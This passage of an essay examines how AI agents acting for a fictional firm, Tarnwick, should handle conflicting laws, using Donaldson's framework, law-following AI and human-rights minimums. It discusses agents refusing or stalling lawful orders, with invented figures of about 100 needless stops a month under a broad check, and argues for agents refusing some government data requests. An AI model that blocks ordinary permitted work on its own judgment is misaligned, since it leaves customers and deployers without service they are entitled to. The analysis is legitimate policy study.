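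Donaldson's test does not fit Task A well. If the parent's country is home and the Netherlands is host, the question is whether a firm can do business in the Netherlands without selling pumps to Cuba. It can, so under the test Tarnwick should not sell them. But the EU regulation forbids Tarnwick to refuse the sale in order to comply with the home country's rule. Donaldson assumes that the host country permits a practice, and the test has no step for a host country that forbids a firm to follow its home country's rule.

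The result also depends on how the manager classifies the conflict. Stark (2015), in *Inverting Donaldson's Framework*, explores treating cultural conflicts as differences in stage of development, and economic conflicts as products of how two economies interact. On this view of economic conflicts, a manager would judge a supplier's low wage differently if the buyer's own prices help to keep it low.

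Enderle (2015), in *‘Business and Human Rights’ from Donaldson to Ruggie*, notes that Donaldson's 1989 book assumes a North American or Western multinational. For a firm from a repressive country, its home norms may be the worse ones. Enderle also finds Donaldson's philosophical justification of the ten rights unpersuasive and thinks the UN principles are probably more useful to managers than the algorithm. An agent could still use the algorithm to distinguish rules that reflect poverty from rules that don't, a distinction the UN principles lack.

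### Does strict law-following help autocrats?

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and co-authors raise this objection to their own proposal. They worry that agents that rigorously follow an autocracy's laws could block acts of resistance, or watch dissidents and report them as the law requires. The agents would then serve "rule by law" instead of the rule of law. They leave the problem for further research.

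An argument for obeying the law that rests on its legitimacy in a republic gives an agent little reason to obey a dictator's decree. But autocracies also have laws against theft and unsafe wiring, and an agent that ignored all of a country's law because of its government would harm the people living there. It makes more sense for the agent to judge each order separately, as it would under the human-rights minimum.

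A human-rights minimum would stop Tarnwick's agent from helping the ministry, but the ministry could still use other AI. A government can run an open model on its own computers and remove the minimum through training, or require companies to remove it before they can sell AI in the country. The minimum therefore protects people mainly when a company holds data that the government doesn't yet have. That still helps the farmer, whose delivery addresses are in Tarnwick's files and perhaps nowhere else.

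The law can leave gaps in democracies too. *In Claude We Trust* (Shany, 2026) discusses a dispute between the US Department of Defense, which wanted to put AI to "any lawful use", and Anthropic, which refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The department turned to OpenAI. Shany agrees with the Oxford scholar Brianna Rosen that this standard leaves a gap, because neither US nor international law clearly forbids those uses in all circumstances. He would rather build human-rights safeguards into the model than leave the limits to a contract between a government and a company.

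### Do legitimacy tests give developers too much power?

Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that a precise rule gives power to whoever writes it, while a broad standard gives power to whoever applies it later. When a developer writes a broad standard, such as "Is this use of power fair?", and its own model applies it, the developer holds both kinds of power. A court applying a broad standard at least has to publish its reasons and face an appeal.

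Mor and colleagues acknowledge that broad standards also have advantages, since they can cover situations nobody foresaw and are harder to get around. The second advantage matters for agents because a deployer can restructure a deal to fall below every merger threshold but can't so easily make it fair.

The human-rights minimum weakens the objection because governments agreed on its list of rights. Mor and colleagues criticise Anthropic for never using the term "human rights" in its 2026 constitution, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration. In their view, human rights would give a model used worldwide an internationally legitimate foundation. Shany, one of the four, is hardly neutral, having also written a proposed AI bill of rights. Their argument is sound but limited. A human-rights minimum would still leave the developer discretion, because a model has to decide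 whether an interference with privacy is "arbitrary".

A developer could reduce its discretion further by using the legitimacy test only for large gains in power, such as control over a whole market or a government. The agent would then draft Tarnwick's tax contract without debating fairness, but would still check whether the Veldhoek deal was legitimate.

### Minor rules and missing facts

The every-applicable-law standard treats a missing tax number on an invoice like a bribe, since both are illegal. It also requires an agent to follow rules that officials have ignored for years. O'Keefe and co-authors accept in *Law-Following AI* that obeying literally every law may be too burdensome, and add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. For example, courts sometimes strike down a bad rule only after someone has broken it.

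An agent can give less weight to minor rules without becoming the "AI henchman" they warn against, provided it judges a breach by the harm it would do and not by the chance of getting caught. The more harmful breach is sometimes the one less likely to be caught. Tarnwick could hand over the farmer's records with no risk of punishment, while a tax office would quickly notice the missing number.

The objection that agents lack the facts is harder to answer. The agent in Task D sees an order and a name. It doesn't know whether the farmer is also under investigation for a real fraud, and the local manager may tell it that she is. The United Nations principles recommend consulting the people affected or, if that isn't possible, independent experts. The order forbids the first, and an agent can't do much of either in the middle of a task.

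The agent has enough reason to stop if it notices that the ministry wants a critic's records, that no court can review the order, and that nobody can undo the disclosure. It doesn't need to know whether the farmer is innocent. An agent that stopped for every police request would obstruct many ordinary investigations, so a request about a stolen pump, signed by a judge, should normally go through.

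### Graded responses and their costs

The objections all become weaker if the agent has more choices than proceeding and refusing. It can start by weighing how serious a possible breach is. The United Nations principles judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. In a doubtful case, the agent should ask if

p × H > D

where p is the chance that the act is wrongful, H is the harm it would then do to others and D is the cost of the delay. If there is a 10% chance that a shipping label is wrong, and a wrong label costs the customer €50, the expected harm is €5. That doesn't justify holding up a delivery at a cost of €200. The farmer's imprisonment has no sensible price in euros, but even a small chance of it outweighs a few days' delay.

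The formula is for cases where the law is in doubt, and it doesn't permit the agent to break a law that clearly applies. It also gives too little weight to laws that protect a government's policy rather than a person. Selling pumps to Cuba may harm nobody, yet US law can punish deliberate breaches of the embargo with prison. For such laws, the agent should go by the maximum penalty, which shows how seriously the legislature took the rule.

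Weighing severity saves time, but it allows some illegal acts. Evidence suggests agents already err in that direction. In tests by Lichkovski and colleagues, even the best model often broke EU law.

The deployer can also state in advance which laws it relies on for each kind of task, and why. *Law-Following AI* suggests that the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow, and disclosure would work equally well for deployers. For Task A, Tarnwick's entry would list Dutch and EU law because the seller is in Rotterdam, and US law because the parent is American. The agent could compare the entry with the ownership chart and object if a law were missing. A manager who wanted to rely on the law of a country with no link to the sale would have to write down a reason, which a regulator might later read.

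This takes lawyers' time at the start but adds almost no delay to each order. The agent will wrongly hold up some lawful tasks because nobody has listed their type yet. Entries also go out of date, so each one needs an expiry date. For example, an entry written in August 2026 would not have reflected the US change to Cuban dollar payments at the end of September.

Refusing concealment is probably the safeguard with the fewest drawbacks. The agent doesn't backdate contracts, write false destinations or hide a buyer's name from a bank, whichever country's law applies. Honest businesses seldom need such things, so wrongful refusals should be rare. The agent must still distinguish lying from keeping a secret. Sealed bids are confidential for good reason, and money-laundering law can forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her. In Task D, the agent should neither delete the records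 nor tell the ministry that they don't exist. If the farmer asks whether anyone has requested her data, the agent can say that it doesn't answer such questions, as long as it gives every customer who asks the same answer.

Direct conflicts, and cases like Task D, should go to a person. In Task D that person should be outside the country, because the ministry can pressure the local manager. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al.) warns that consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would make agents dramatically less efficient, but it gives no figures.

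Suppose Tarnwick's agent handles 5,000 orders a month, of which five involve a real conflict. A broad check catches all five but also stops 2% of the others, which means about 100 false alarms a month. A narrower check, which covers only laws that another country forbids the firm to obey and legal orders to disclose personal data, stops 0.1% of the others, or about five.

| | Broad check | Narrow check |
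|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts caught | 5 | 5 |
| Lawful orders stopped by mistake | 100 | 5 |
| Share of stops that were unnecessary | 95% | 50% |
| Lawyers' time at half an hour each | 52.5 hours | 5 hours |

These rates are invented, and in practice the narrow check would miss some real conflicts. If the legal department takes two days to answer, the broad check needlessly delays a hundred customers by two days. A real conflict can take much longer to resolve. The British licences in the UniCredit case took months, and a Cuban buyer is unlikely to wait that long for a pump.

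No one seems to have published a measurement of how often agents refuse lawful cross-border work. Developers do track whether their models refuse harmless requests, and according to *Law-Following AI* they typically report that the best models do so fairly rarely. But those checks cover what a model will write, not whether an agent will ship an order. Tarnwick could measure its own rate by having a lawyer review fifty stopped orders and fifty completed ones every month. The review would also show whether the agent should have stopped any of the completed orders.
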